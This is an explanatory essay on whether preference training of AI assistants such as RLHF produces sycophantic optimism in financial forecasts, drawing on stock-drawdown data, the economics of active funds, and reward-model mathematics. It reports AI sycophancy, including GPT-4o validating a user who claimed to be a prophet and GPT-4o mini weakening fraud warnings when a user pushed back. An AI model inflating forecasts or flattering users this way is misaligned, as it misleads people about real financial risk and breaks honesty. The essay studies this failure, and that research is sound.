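# Do AI assistants trained on human preferences learn to give hopeful advice instead of accurate forecasts?

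## The question and what would answer it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, which write by predicting what text comes next. Their makers then train them further, partly on human preferences, so that people find the answers useful and pleasant. Some people ask them about money. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) cites figures showing that 19% of retail investors across 13 countries, and 30% of those in the United States, use AI tools to choose or change investments. A forecast can please the person who reads it today and turn out wrong in two years. Training on people's immediate approval might therefore teach an assistant to give hopeful advice instead of accurate forecasts.

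A user whose stock has fallen 52% from its peak might ask whether it will recover. A hopeful assistant could reply that most stocks that fall by about half get back to their old high, and cite a respectable source. *Drawdowns and Recoveries* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2025) followed more than 6,500 US companies from 1985 to 2024. Of the stocks whose worst fall was between 50 and 55%, 77% later regained their peak, on average two years after the low. But those stocks never fell more than 55% from their peak, and the user cannot know whether theirs will fall further. A stock that ends up losing 97% also passes through 52% on the way down, and only 16% of the stocks that lost 95% or more regained their peak. Among all the stocks in the data whose worst fall was 50% or more, about 42% recovered.

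Even that number is rough. Mauboussin and Callahan left out companies that went bankrupt or lost their stock-exchange listing for cause, which makes recovery look more common than it is. They also counted only each stock's single worst fall, which leaves out earlier halvings from which the stock recovered. Still, an accurate answer would be something like "a bit less than an even chance, and nobody can tell you whether it has hit bottom", though the user would probably prefer a more hopeful one.

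### How training on preferences works

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces George W. Bush's name, followed by fragments of web pages. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into the chat model that people use. Preference training is the part of post-training that adjusts the model toward answers people prefer, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

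The classic recipe, as Lambert describes it, comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI presented in 2022. Developers first train the base model on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer questions. People then compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, usually a second language model that outputs a single number rating an answer's quality. InstructGPT's reward model was trained using 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the assistant writes answers to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

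The standard way to fit a reward model, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices through one equation:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and only their difference matters. If people pick the hopeful answer over the accurate one 55 times in 100, the fitted scores differ by about 0.2. If they pick it 73 times in 100, the scores differ by about 1. The reward gap is the average difference in score between two types of answer to the same questions. The equation doesn't include whether the stock recovered, and raters compare the answers years before anyone could know.

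People who buy investment funds are in a similar position. An active fund employs managers who pick investments to try to beat the market, while an index fund holds the market, or a fixed part of it, at low cost. Most active funds do worse after fees, yet many investors keep paying for them. One explanation is that they value the hope, trust and confident story that come with an active fund. The parallel is suggestive but limited, because a fund buyer has savings at stake, while someone paid to compare AI answers usually has no stake in the stock.

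### Hope, confidence, agreement and kindness

"Hopeful" covers several different things, and it is easy to measure one and draw conclusions about another. Suppose the honest odds for the fallen stock are 42%. An assistant might then produce any of these:

- a forecast that is too favourable: "There's about a 75% chance you'll see the old high again."
- an answer that is too confident: "That stock is never coming back."
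- agreement with a belief the user has stated: "You're right, the market has misjudged this company."
- encouragement that leaves the forecast intact: "That's a painful loss, and you were sensible to ask before acting; a full recovery is a little less likely than not."

Only the first three can mislead the user about the odds. The warmth of a reply is a poor guide to which one it contains. Lambert gives a blunt reply and a supportive reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply opens with "You'll be fine", which is an optimistic forecast. The supportive reply acknowledges the stress and suggests a practice run and some rest, but doesn't predict how the talk will go.

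Confidence is measured by calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the stocks to which a calibrated adviser gives a 40% chance of recovering, about 40% recover. An overconfident adviser is poorly calibrated but may be too gloomy, as in the example above. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, point out that the usual calibration scores add up errors regardless of direction. A model with an average error of five points could be too hopeful throughout, too gloomy throughout, or a mix of the two. So a bad calibration score is not evidence that a model is too hopeful unless its errors are shown to run in that direction.

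Agreement is the best studied of the four. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it sacrifices accuracy to tell users what they believe or want to hear, but they mostly test whether it agrees with users' beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), for instance, counts a failure when an answer endorses a false view that the prompt states or implies. A user's hopes can differ from their beliefs. If a shareholder writes "I think it's finished" but hopes to be wrong, an assistant that agrees will be gloomy, while one that comforts will be cheerful. The stock example raises the narrower problem of sycophantic optimism, meaning a forecast shifted toward the outcome the user hopes for because such answers win approval.

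### Four links in the chain

For preference training to produce sycophantic optimism that matters to anyone, four things have to be true together.

1. People reward hope. When two answers differ only in the forecast, they favour the rosier one even where it is less accurate.
2. Reward models pick this up and score the rosier forecast higher.
3. Training toward those scores makes the assistant's own forecasts rosier than they were before.
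4. The rosier forecasts change what users do, such as holding a stock they would otherwise have sold.

Any step in this causal chain could fail. Raters with no money in the stock may not care whether it recovers, and may prefer the answer that sounds better informed. A reward model may learn to favor sympathy without favoring inflated odds of recovery. Training may dilute a small reward gap with other goals, or it may enlarge the gap; Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for when it grows. A user who has already decided to hold may ignore the assistant.

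For agreement with beliefs, researchers have good evidence on the first three links. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response when it matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Optimising against those reward models sometimes made responses less truthful. Shapira and colleagues then worked out how a bias in raters' choices leads to a reward gap, which then changes the model's behaviour. None of this evidence is about hope. Lambert writes that preference data can give too much weight to support and confidence relative to accuracy, but his example is an extreme case of agreement. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model validated a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

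### Other ways to get a hopeful model

Suppose someone shows that a finished assistant gives rosy forecasts. It could have got that way without any rater's help.

A chat model may inherit its hopefulness from its base model. Psychologists have documented since at least 1980 that people overestimate their chances of good outcomes, and a base model learns from what people write. If inheritance fully explains the hopefulness, the base model should already be as hopeful as the chat model built on it.

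Another explanation is forecasting error. An assistant that quotes the 77% figure for a stock that may still be falling has misread a table, and would make the same mistake for any user. Powdthavee's experiment, which put investment questions to seven models, shows the difference between this kind of error and sycophancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave weak warnings about medium-risk products in its first reply, averaging 1.93 on a five-point scale against 3.60 for Claude, which looks like misjudgment of risk. GPT-4o mini began with strong warnings about fraudulent schemes, but its score dropped by an average of 2.33 points when the user pushed back, and that looks like sycophancy.

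*The Price of Agreement* (2026), a study of sycophancy in financial AI, defines sycophancy as a willingness to make mistakes that the system would not have made without knowing about the user. An easy test, then, is to ask about a stock once as its worried owner and once without saying anything about the user, and compare the forecasts. However, this test would miss a model that raters have taught to be cheerful with everyone, because both forecasts would be equally optimistic.

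The last rival explanation is that models tend to affirm whatever the question proposes. Cho and Koshiyama have a model estimate the probability that something succeeds and, separately, the probability that it fails. The two should sum to 100, and the optimism score is in effect the sum minus 100. If a venture has even odds, a model that gives 60% to success and 60% to failure scores +20, although it leans neither way. A model that gives 80% to success and 20% to failure scores zero, despite being badly overoptimistic. A high score can thus come from a tendency to affirm. This shows up in Cho and Koshiyama's own data, where GPT-5.4-mini's average estimates for good and bad outcomes are both above 50, and they describe its score as joint inflation.

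Whether models tend to say yes depends on the model. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts and found that in English they leaned toward "no", mostly regardless of whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on moral dilemmas, balancing the wording, order and labels of the options. Several still favored the affirmative verdict. The strongest affirmative bias was 0.42 out of a maximum of 1, in GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning switched off, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the word "no". Huang notes that the affirmative bias does not imply sycophancy, since the prompts contain no user opinion to flatter. Any study that infers optimism from yes-or-no questions, or from probabilities for a single stated outcome, has to measure yes-or-no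 bias in the model it tests.

### Approval is one signal among several

Comparing a base model with its chat version can separate optimism inherited from pretraining from optimism added later. But it can't show by itself that preference training added the optimism, because developers now use several other signals in post-training. Lambert describes the main ones. In AI feedback, a language model compares answers instead of a person, at a cost of less than a cent per judgment rather than a dollar or more. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude partly on a constitution, a set of written principles that a model uses to critique and compare answers. Developers also use rubrics, which break down a good answer to each prompt into a checklist, and checkable rewards, which depend on whether an answer passes a test, such as whether code runs correctly or a mathematical result is right.

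Training signals that don't come from human raters need not reflect the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues observe that a reward meant to track correctness favours agreement only if it is badly specified, whereas a reward learned from people favours agreement whenever those people do. A developer could in principle reward accuracy directly by scoring forecasts for past stocks against what later happened to them. AI feedback is a less certain protection. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, while AI preference data is clean but biased. A judging model biased towards hopeful answers would presumably favour them very consistently.

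The leading developers don't publish the full details of how they combine the parts of a chat model's training. A difference between a base model and its chat version therefore reflects all of that training together. To show that training for human approval made forecasts more optimistic, an experimenter has to change the preference data or the reward model and keep everything else the same.

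## Why investors pay for funds that lag the market

In 1996 the economist Martin Gruber asked why people kept putting money into active funds when the average one trailed a suitable index by about 0.65 percentage points a year. CFA Institute's *Another Puzzle* (1997), a digest of his paper, gives one answer, and economists have since proposed several others, including hope. How much fund buyers can show about what people reward in an adviser depends on how much of their behaviour the answers other than hope explain.

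### The record

In *The Cost of Active Investing*, French (2008) used a different method from Gruber and reached nearly the same figure. He added up what investors in US stocks spent on fund fees, institutional managers, hedge funds and trading, then subtracted what they would have spent if almost everyone had held the market. From 1980 to 2006, the difference averaged 0.67% of the whole market's value each year. In 2006 it came to $101.8 billion, or more than $330 for every person in the United States. Before costs, one active investor's trading gain is another's loss, so active investors as a group earn the market's return minus whatever they spend trying to beat it. Their spending makes prices more accurate, but they get very little of that benefit themselves.

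*Active Thinking* (Chicago Booth Review, 2012) cites a study in which US active equity funds together lagged the market by about one percentage point a year over 23 years. Over 30 years, $100,000 grows to about $574,000 at 6% a year but only about $432,000 at 5%, which is about a quarter less. With French's figure of 0.67 points, the loss is still about $100,000. The investor is unlikely to notice, because even a one-point gap is only $1,000 in the first year, which the account can gain or lose in a day.

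S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500 index of large US companies, regularly counts how many of the active funds on sale at the start of a period survive and beat their benchmark. S&P's *SPIVA By the Numbers* explains that all other funds, including those that closed or merged, count as underperformers. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) counts funds in much the same way, but compares them with index funds that an investor could have bought, after fees. The table also draws on Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, for the latest half-year, and on Swedroe, in *Active Management’s Persistent Failure*, for S&P's 20-year figure. "Large-cap" funds hold shares in large companies.

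| Active funds | Compared with | Period | Closed or behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US large-cap | S&P 500 | First half of 2026 | 67% | Ganti and colleagues |
| US large-cap | S&P 500 | 2025 | 79% | S&P Dow Jones Indices |
| US large-cap | S&P 500 | Five years to end of 2025 | 89% | S&P Dow Jones Indices |
| All US equity | S&P 1500 | 20 years to end of 2025 | 95% | Swedroe |
| US large-cap | Index funds | Ten years to June 2026 | 87% | Morningstar |
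| Bonds | Index funds | Ten years to June 2026 | 55% | Morningstar |
| All categories studied | Index funds | Ten years to June 2026 | 75% | Morningstar |

*Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that a majority of large-cap funds beat the S&P 500 in only three of 25 years. The long-run percentages slightly overstate failure because they count closed funds as failures, though some may have been ahead of the index when they closed. Among core large-cap funds, closed funds account for most of the failures over 20 years but only a minority over one year. S&P has a commercial interest in index funds, but French's arithmetic supports the same conclusion without S&P's data.

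### Looking for a skilled manager

An investor might know all this and still try to find one of the few good managers, and Gruber thought that some did. Shares in an ordinary mutual fund sell for the value of the assets inside it, so if skill lasts, a careful buyer can get a good manager without paying extra for the shares. Gruber found that past returns helped to forecast later ones, and that investors who moved their money each year on that basis did better as a result. But plenty of money stayed in funds with poor prospects. He supposed that it belonged to a "disadvantaged clientele" of people who didn't know better, had restricted choices or faced tax costs if they moved.

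In Jonathan Berk and Richard Green's 2004 theory, investors compete for access to skilled managers, who charge more, and this competition uses up the advantage that a skilled manager could have passed on to clients. That would explain why investors in active funds don't beat the market, but Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) object in *Money Doctors* that these investors trail the market on average after fees. They add that many investors also pay large fees to the brokers and advisers who choose the funds, and that funds with high fees tend to perform poorly even before fees are deducted. *Yet Another Puzzle?*, a study of active equity funds, documents this last pattern and offers a reason for it. Investors differ in how much they respond to performance, and funds set their fees accordingly, charging more when their clients respond less.

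Pastor and Stambaugh have a more ingenious defence of the fund buyer, which Chicago Booth Review describes. The more money investors put into active funds, the harder it is for managers to find underpriced stocks. An investor who sees active funds doing badly should therefore take out only some money, because other investors will be leaving too and the remaining managers will have less competition. Investors also learn only slowly how strong this effect is, since the industry's size barely changes from one year to the next. In Pastor and Stambaugh's calculations, a sensible investor's allocation to active funds falls gradually from about 90% in 1962 to 70% in 2006. If investors had believed that the industry's size made no difference, they would have abandoned active funds entirely by 1969.

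This explains well why the industry is large and shrinks slowly, but not which funds people hold. Morningstar found that over the ten years to June 2026, 33% of the cheapest fifth of active funds beat comparable index funds, against 20% of the most expensive fifth. An investor searching rationally for skill has no obvious reason to hold the most expensive funds.

The theory fits institutions such as pension funds much better than private savers. Foster and Warren (2015), in *Why Might Investors Choose Active Management?*, modelled investors who believe they can pick good managers and expect to replace those who disappoint. They found that choosing active management can make sense at the fees institutions pay, but they could explain it at the fees some retail investors pay only by adding errors of judgment. Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse (2019), in *Asset managers*, used data on $18 trillion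 of assets and found that actively managed institutional accounts beat their benchmarks by 0.44 percentage points a year after fees between 2000 and 2012. The gain came from leaning toward certain broad types of investment, but the institutions could not have got a better return for the risk by assembling their own mix of the index and institutional funds then on sale.

### Trust that makes risk feel smaller

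Gennaioli and colleagues drop the assumption that clients mainly pay for performance. They describe a nervous saver who would otherwise leave everything in the bank, and who hires a trusted manager much as a patient returns to a familiar doctor. Trust in the manager gives the saver enough "peace of mind" to take risks that pay off on average. This trust comes from personal contact, familiarity and advertising, not from the manager's record.

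In their model, a saver divides one unit of wealth between a safe account and a risky portfolio. The portfolio earns $R$ more than the safe account on average, and its returns have a variance of $\sigma$, which measures how widely they spread. The manager takes a fee $f$ on whatever is in the portfolio. If the saver puts a share $x$ of their wealth at risk, their satisfaction is

$$U = R_f + x(R - f) - \frac{a}{2}\,x^2\sigma$$

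where $R_f$ is what the safe account pays and $a$ is the saver's anxiety about taking risk with this particular manager. Savers on their own have infinite anxiety and take no risk at all. The best choice of $x$ works out as

$$x = \frac{R - f}{a\sigma}$$

so a calmer saver puts more money at risk.

Suppose the portfolio earns an average of 6 points more than the bank, with a variance of 0.04, so returns typically vary by about 20 points around the average. The saver's anxiety is 3 with a trusted manager, who charges 1%, and 6 with a stranger, who offers the same portfolio for free. With the trusted manager, the saver puts 42% of their wealth in the portfolio and expects to end up about 2.1 points ahead of the bank. With the stranger, they would put in only 25% and expect to end up 1.5 points ahead. The saver stays with the trusted manager and pays the fee because, on the model's own measure,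 the gain over the bank is nearly 40% larger.

Managers can keep charging even though they compete. The model has two of them, and each is the favourite of half the savers. A number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 describes how unevenly savers trust the two, and the fee settles at

$$f = \frac{\theta}{1+\theta}\cdot\frac{R}{2}$$

If everyone trusts both managers equally, $\theta$ is 0 and competition drives the fee to zero. If $\theta$ is 1, the managers take a quarter of the extra return. With $R$ at 6 points and $\theta$ at 0.5, the fee is one point a year, the same as the gap in the 30-year example. The saver's general level of anxiety doesn't appear in the formula, so a manager can charge a higher rate only if the client would be more anxious with someone else. Every client trails the market by the amount of the fee but is still better off than with everything in the bank.

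Savers in the basic model pay for these funds while knowing the true expected return, so the explanation doesn't require a false forecast. They are buying something like encouragement that leaves a forecast unchanged. But Gennaioli and colleagues also describe trust as narrowing the range of returns the saver expects. If the real range stays the same, the saver has become overconfident as well as calmer.

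In the model, managers can profit from savers' wrong beliefs, such as expecting too much from a sector that has recently done well. Managers can charge a fraction of the return clients expect, and clients who expect more also invest more, so the manager's profit rises with the square of the expected return. A client who expects technology stocks to beat the bank by 9 points instead of 6 brings in 2.25 times as much profit, and a manager who corrected that client would lose the extra. Managers instead offer the popular fund and let clients buy too much of it, even when the managers know it is overpriced, which Gennaioli and colleagues call pandering. A reputation for good results could restrain managers over time, but trust weakens that restraint because trusting clients are slow to leave. The equivalent of pandering in an AI assistant is agreeing with something the user already believes.

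Germann, Loos and Weber (2018), in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, tested the calming effect in a laboratory. Participants first played a trust game, in which one player sends any part of 100 tokens to another, the experimenters triple the amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. Each participant then invested 100 tokens through two "managers", who were other participants, after seeing how much each had been willing to send back. Participants knew that both managers offered the same two assets, a safe one that earned nothing and a risky one with an average return of 6%. The more trustworthy manager charged 1.5% and the other 0.75%, but participants still put about 16% more into the risky asset when they invested through the more trustworthy one. In a second task, participants named the most they would pay the more trustworthy manager for the same investment that the other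 offered at a fee of 0.75%. The average was 1.95%.

Some participants said they expected higher returns from the trustworthy manager, and others said they wanted to reward the manager, but the experiment made both impossible. The effect held among participants who reported neither motive. *Trust and delegated investing* (Germann, Mertes and colleagues, 2025), the published version, reports the same pattern. Because everyone knew the returns, the experiment comes closer than any other study of fund buyers to isolating a single motive. However, that motive is trust, and the experiment did not vary the forecast.

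Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Germann and colleagues describe a study by Kostovetsky of fund companies that announced a change of owner. Clients withdrew about 7% of the assets over the next 12 months, and private investors and clients of expensive funds reacted most strongly. Damaged trust would explain this, but so would a reasonable worry that the new owner might replace the managers. Other researchers found that clients who had been with their adviser longer took more financial risk. This also fits the theory, but bolder clients may simply stay longer.

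The comfort investors pay for may not depend on a human relationship. In an experiment reported in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023), young adults could tie their pay to a human fund manager or to an investment algorithm. They cared about returns and had no strong preference between the two. In an online experiment reported in *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues), clients preferred algorithms to finance professionals.

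### The belief that hard work must pay

Heaton and Pennington (2018), in *How Active Management Survives*, think the explanation based on trust is too generous to investors, because it gives them a sensible motive for what the paper considers a plain mistake. They suspect that savers expect effort to improve results in the stock market, as it does in most of life, even though doing nothing usually works better there.

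To test this, they asked 1,004 people over 30 with household incomes above $100,000 whether a fund was more likely to earn a good return this year, or to earn a good return *and* employ analysts who work hard to find the best stocks. The second can't be more likely, because it requires the first to be true too. Yet 62.8% chose it, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. People who said they knew something about investing did hardly any better than the rest. In a second survey of 1,001 people, the added detail was that a successful former Goldman Sachs trader had founded the fund and that it employed Harvard-trained physicists, along with economists and statisticians with doctorates. This time 31% made the error.

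The surveys show that people make the mistake, but they are weak evidence that belief in hard work causes it. People also make it on questions that have nothing to do with work. In a classic version of the problem, 58% judged it more likely that a man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. If the work ethic were the main cause, its firm believers should have erred much more often than everyone else. In the first survey, 65% of them erred, against 59.4% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance (p = .07). The link in the second survey was about as weak (p = .09). Some respondents may also have read the first option as a fund *without* hard-working analysts, in which case their answer was not a mistake. Nobody in either survey had to choose between real funds or pay a fee.

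It seems safe to conclude only that many people, including people who say they know about investing, find a good result more likely when the forecast gives a plausible account of how it will happen. Laboratory experiments have tested the separate question of whether people also prefer an adviser who sounds sure.

### Past winners, advertising and advisers

French thinks the main reason may be that many people don't know they would do better by switching to passive investing. Financial firms generally say that active investing is easy and profitable, and the financial press repeats this message with stories about undervalued stocks and successful managers. He puts overconfidence second, because investors who know that the average active investor loses to the market can still expect to be above average.

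Recent success is a poor guide to choosing a fund, though funds that have done well tend to attract new money, as Ganti notes. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* followed large-cap funds over five years, and only 4.5% of those that began in the top half stayed there every year. If each year's ranking were a coin toss, about 6% would have done so. Gruber did find that past returns had some predictive value, but his data are older and his test was less strict. A fund fails S&P's test if it slips just below the middle once in five years. Otuteye and Siddiquee (2020), in *Underperformance of Actively Managed Portfolios*, attribute investors' reliance on past success to the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a run of success will continue. They also suggest that some investors keep their funds because they feel intimidated, or because people generally prefer to leave things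 as they are.

Fund advertisements seem to emphasize the people managing the money more than their returns. Gennaioli and colleagues report that many leading investment managers, and nearly all registered advisers, advertise trust, experience and dependability instead of past performance. Heaton and Pennington find that advertisements stress research and effort far more than returns, and quote the hedge fund Citadel's claim that its people "work harder and see farther". Companies with poor results have good reason to talk about something else. But if their advertisements give investors hope, they mostly do so indirectly, by describing the kind of people investors would expect to succeed.

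In a 2012 audit study, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained people to pose as clients and tested whether financial advisers correct clients' mistaken beliefs. According to Gennaioli and colleagues, the advisers instead steered investors toward funds in sectors that had recently done well, going along with the tendency to expect past returns to continue. Commission is one likely motive. Gennaioli and colleagues also cite evidence that investors who rely more on advice trade more and are more likely to buy the products that salespeople have an incentive to sell.

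Advisers may also believe their own advice. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found that many advisers in Canada held the same costly beliefs as their clients and invested their own money accordingly. Such an adviser recommends an expensive fund without wanting to please or exploit the client, so changing how the adviser is paid would not help much. An assistant that inherited its optimism from its base model would be in a similar position.

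### Do investors pay for hope itself?

An active fund might beat the market, which an index fund is designed only to match. Its owner can enjoy that prospect for years before learning the result. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker built a theory on the pleasure people take in hopeful expectations. A small change to the Money Doctors model shows why mild optimism might be worth having. If a saver overestimates the portfolio's extra return by 10%, expecting, for example, 6.6 points instead of 6, the saver invests a little too much. Ignoring fees, and measured in the model's units, the gain the saver anticipates rises by 21%, while the gain justified by the true odds falls by only 1%. If the saver overestimates the extra return by 50%, the anticipated gain rises by 125%, but the justified gain falls by 25%.

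A little false hope does almost no harm, but the harm becomes serious as the hope grows. This makes false hope a poor fit as an explanation for why people buy active funds, where a fee of one percentage point a year takes a quarter of the final sum over 30 years. Savers may treat that loss as small because it builds too slowly for them to notice, but then they are misjudging the fees as well as enjoying their hopes.

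French mentions a related idea from Meir Statman, who argues that people choose investments partly for what those investments express. Some accept a lower return for the bragging rights of owning a fund that has done well, or for the prestige of a separately managed account. This pleasure has more to do with status than with the future. Heaton and Pennington doubt that pleasure explains much. They argue that people invest to have more money later, and their respondents seemed to think that active management produces better returns.

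No study of fund buyers separates hope from the other motives. A saver may believe a rosy forecast because of an advertisement or because believing it is pleasant, and either way buys the same fund at the same fee. To tell these reasons apart, an experimenter would have to offer identical portfolios at identical fees through equally trusted advisers, and vary only how favourable the forecast was. Participants would also need access to the true odds, so that ignorance couldn't explain their choice. Germann and colleagues ran an experiment with most of these features, but they varied trust in the adviser and kept the forecast fixed.

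Gennaioli and colleagues cite work by Bhattacharya and others in which investors ignored unbiased advice. This counts against ignorance as the whole explanation, because people who merely lacked the facts should have welcomed them. The investors may have been protecting a hope, but they may equally have distrusted the source or not wanted to bother changing their investments.

### The move to index funds

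Chicago Booth Review quotes industry figures showing that active funds held about 87% of the money in US equity mutual funds at the end of 2008. Index funds have since grown much larger. By the start of 2024, they held slightly more money than active funds across the whole US fund market, a broader measure that also includes bond funds and exchange-traded funds.

People who stay with active funds have also become harder to overcharge. French found that the average cost of owning a US equity mutual fund fell from 2.08% of assets in 1980 to 0.95% in 2006. Morningstar reports that over the ten years to June 2026, the average dollar in active funds did better than the average active fund in 16 of 20 categories, which suggests that investors favour the cheaper and better ones. Similarly, Swedroe's 20-year figures show that US equity funds trailed the index by 2.59 percentage points a year when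 every fund is counted equally, but by 1.47 when funds are weighted by the money in them.

Pastor and Stambaugh's slow learners would behave roughly like this, and so would anxious savers who gradually came to trust the companies that sell index funds. A preference for hope could have kept some people in active funds, but it was evidently not strong enough to keep most of the money there once a much cheaper alternative was easy to buy and the results were published twice a year. Still, the change was slow. Alfred Cowles, whose early work Ganti describes, reported in 1933 that the best stock market forecasters' records were probably due to chance, and active funds still held 87% of the money 75 years later.

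## How a small preference for hope could grow in training

Training can enlarge a preference for hope, so even one too weak to keep most investors' money in active funds could matter in an AI assistant. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically how training enlarges a preference for agreement. Their central results hold for any behaviour detectable in an answer, so the mathematics also covers hopeful forecasts, though applying it to hope extends their paper.

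Suppose that before preference training, a model asked about the stock that has fallen 52% gives a hopeful answer ("about a 75% chance of recovery") 30% of the time and an accurate one ("about 42%") the other 70%. Suppose also that raters comparing the two answers pick the hopeful one 55% of the time.

### From choices to scores

A comparison between two hopeful answers can't teach a reward model anything about hope versus accuracy. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each type, can create a reward gap between the types. If raters pick the hopeful answer with probability $p$, the Bradley-Terry equation turned round gives

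$$r_{\text{hopeful}} - r_{\text{accurate}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is ln(55/45), or about 0.20, in the example. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the average of this quantity over all mixed pairs. They prove that the reward gap equals the bias exactly if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the developer has unlimited data.

Real raters don't fit the model perfectly, and the misfit may cancel out a small bias. If all the actual and predicted win rates in mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, Shapira and colleagues' bound guarantees a positive gap from a 55-to-45 preference only if the predicted win rates are off by less than about 1.8 percentage points on average. With larger errors, the gap could remain, vanish or reverse.

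Checking raters against each other won't reveal a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases that come from raters' shared working conditions. A shared preference for good news would go undetected for the same reason.

Who rates the answers may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they may share the misconception in the question. It seems at least as plausible that these users also reward hope more. A shareholder rating a forecast for their own stock wants the stock to recover, while a paid rater probably doesn't care whether it does.

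### What training does with the gap

Shapira and colleagues write the aim of training, high scores with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's probability of giving each possible answer, and $\pi$ is the trained model's. The first term is the average score. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero if nothing has changed. The starting model has typically already been fine-tuned, despite the label "base", as *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes.

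In Shapira and colleagues' notation, $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty smaller, so training pushes harder toward high scores. Most papers use $\beta$ for the inverse. In *Understanding Reference Policies*, $\beta$ multiplies the penalty, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides the reward by $\beta$, where Shapira and colleagues multiply by it. A value of 0.1 in the common notation is therefore 10 in Shapira and colleagues' notation.

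The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\; e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Training multiplies the old probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{\beta \times \text{reward}}$, and $Z$ rescales the results to add up to 1. If all answers of the same type have the same reward, the odds of a hopeful answer are multiplied by $e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$, which here is $(55/45)^{\beta}$. The starting odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. At $\beta = 5$ the factor is 2.73, so the odds rise to 1.17 and the hopeful share to 54%.

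| How often raters pick the hopeful answer | Hopeful share before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in 100 | 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 55 in 100 | 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 45 in 100 | 30% | 26% | 14% | 5% |

The percentages stay the same even if scores vary within each type, as long as they vary in the same way for hopeful and accurate answers.

Training can also greatly exaggerate the raters' preference. If the model had started with an even split, $\beta = 1$ would give a hopeful share of 55%, the same rate at which raters chose hope. At $\beta = 10$, the share would be 88% with no change in the raters' preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which there is no penalty and the model gives only the answer that the majority prefers, however small the majority.

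None of these figures is an estimate for an actual assistant. Real training algorithms only approximate the ideal solution, and the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

### When a behaviour grows

The general result covers cases where scores vary in any way. Let $g$ be 1 for a hopeful answer and 0 for an accurate one. Then

$$\text{change in hopeful share} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

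where the covariance, calculated over the starting model's answers, is positive if hopeful answers tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$. Hope therefore grows if hopeful answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones, and shrinks if they are underrepresented. When training is weak, the change is roughly $\beta$ times the reward gap times the share of each type. For the example at $\beta = 1$, that is 0.20 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 4 percentage points, which matches the table.

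This condition can hold even if raters have no preference for hope itself. If they like warm, detailed answers, and the model's answers of that kind happen to be more hopeful, training will increase hope along with warmth. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking. They derived the same kind of covariance law and recognised it as the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average.

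They then tested it on a small language model, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included an answer suggested by "another person", but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of nine training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion on the test questions. When they were right only 10% or 25% of the time, the final models hardly followed them. Training made the model follow suggestions more when doing so had gone together with being right. Training could increase hopefulness in the same way, even if the reward doesn't directly measure it, for instance if a developer scored forecasts only against stocks from a long rising market.

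Comparing average scores can also mislead. Suppose that nine in ten hopeful answers are mildly hopeful and beat the accurate answer 60 times in 100, while the tenth promises that recovery is certain and wins only once in 100. Hopeful answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average score is about 0.09 lower than the accurate answers' score, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns very low scores to answers that almost always lose.

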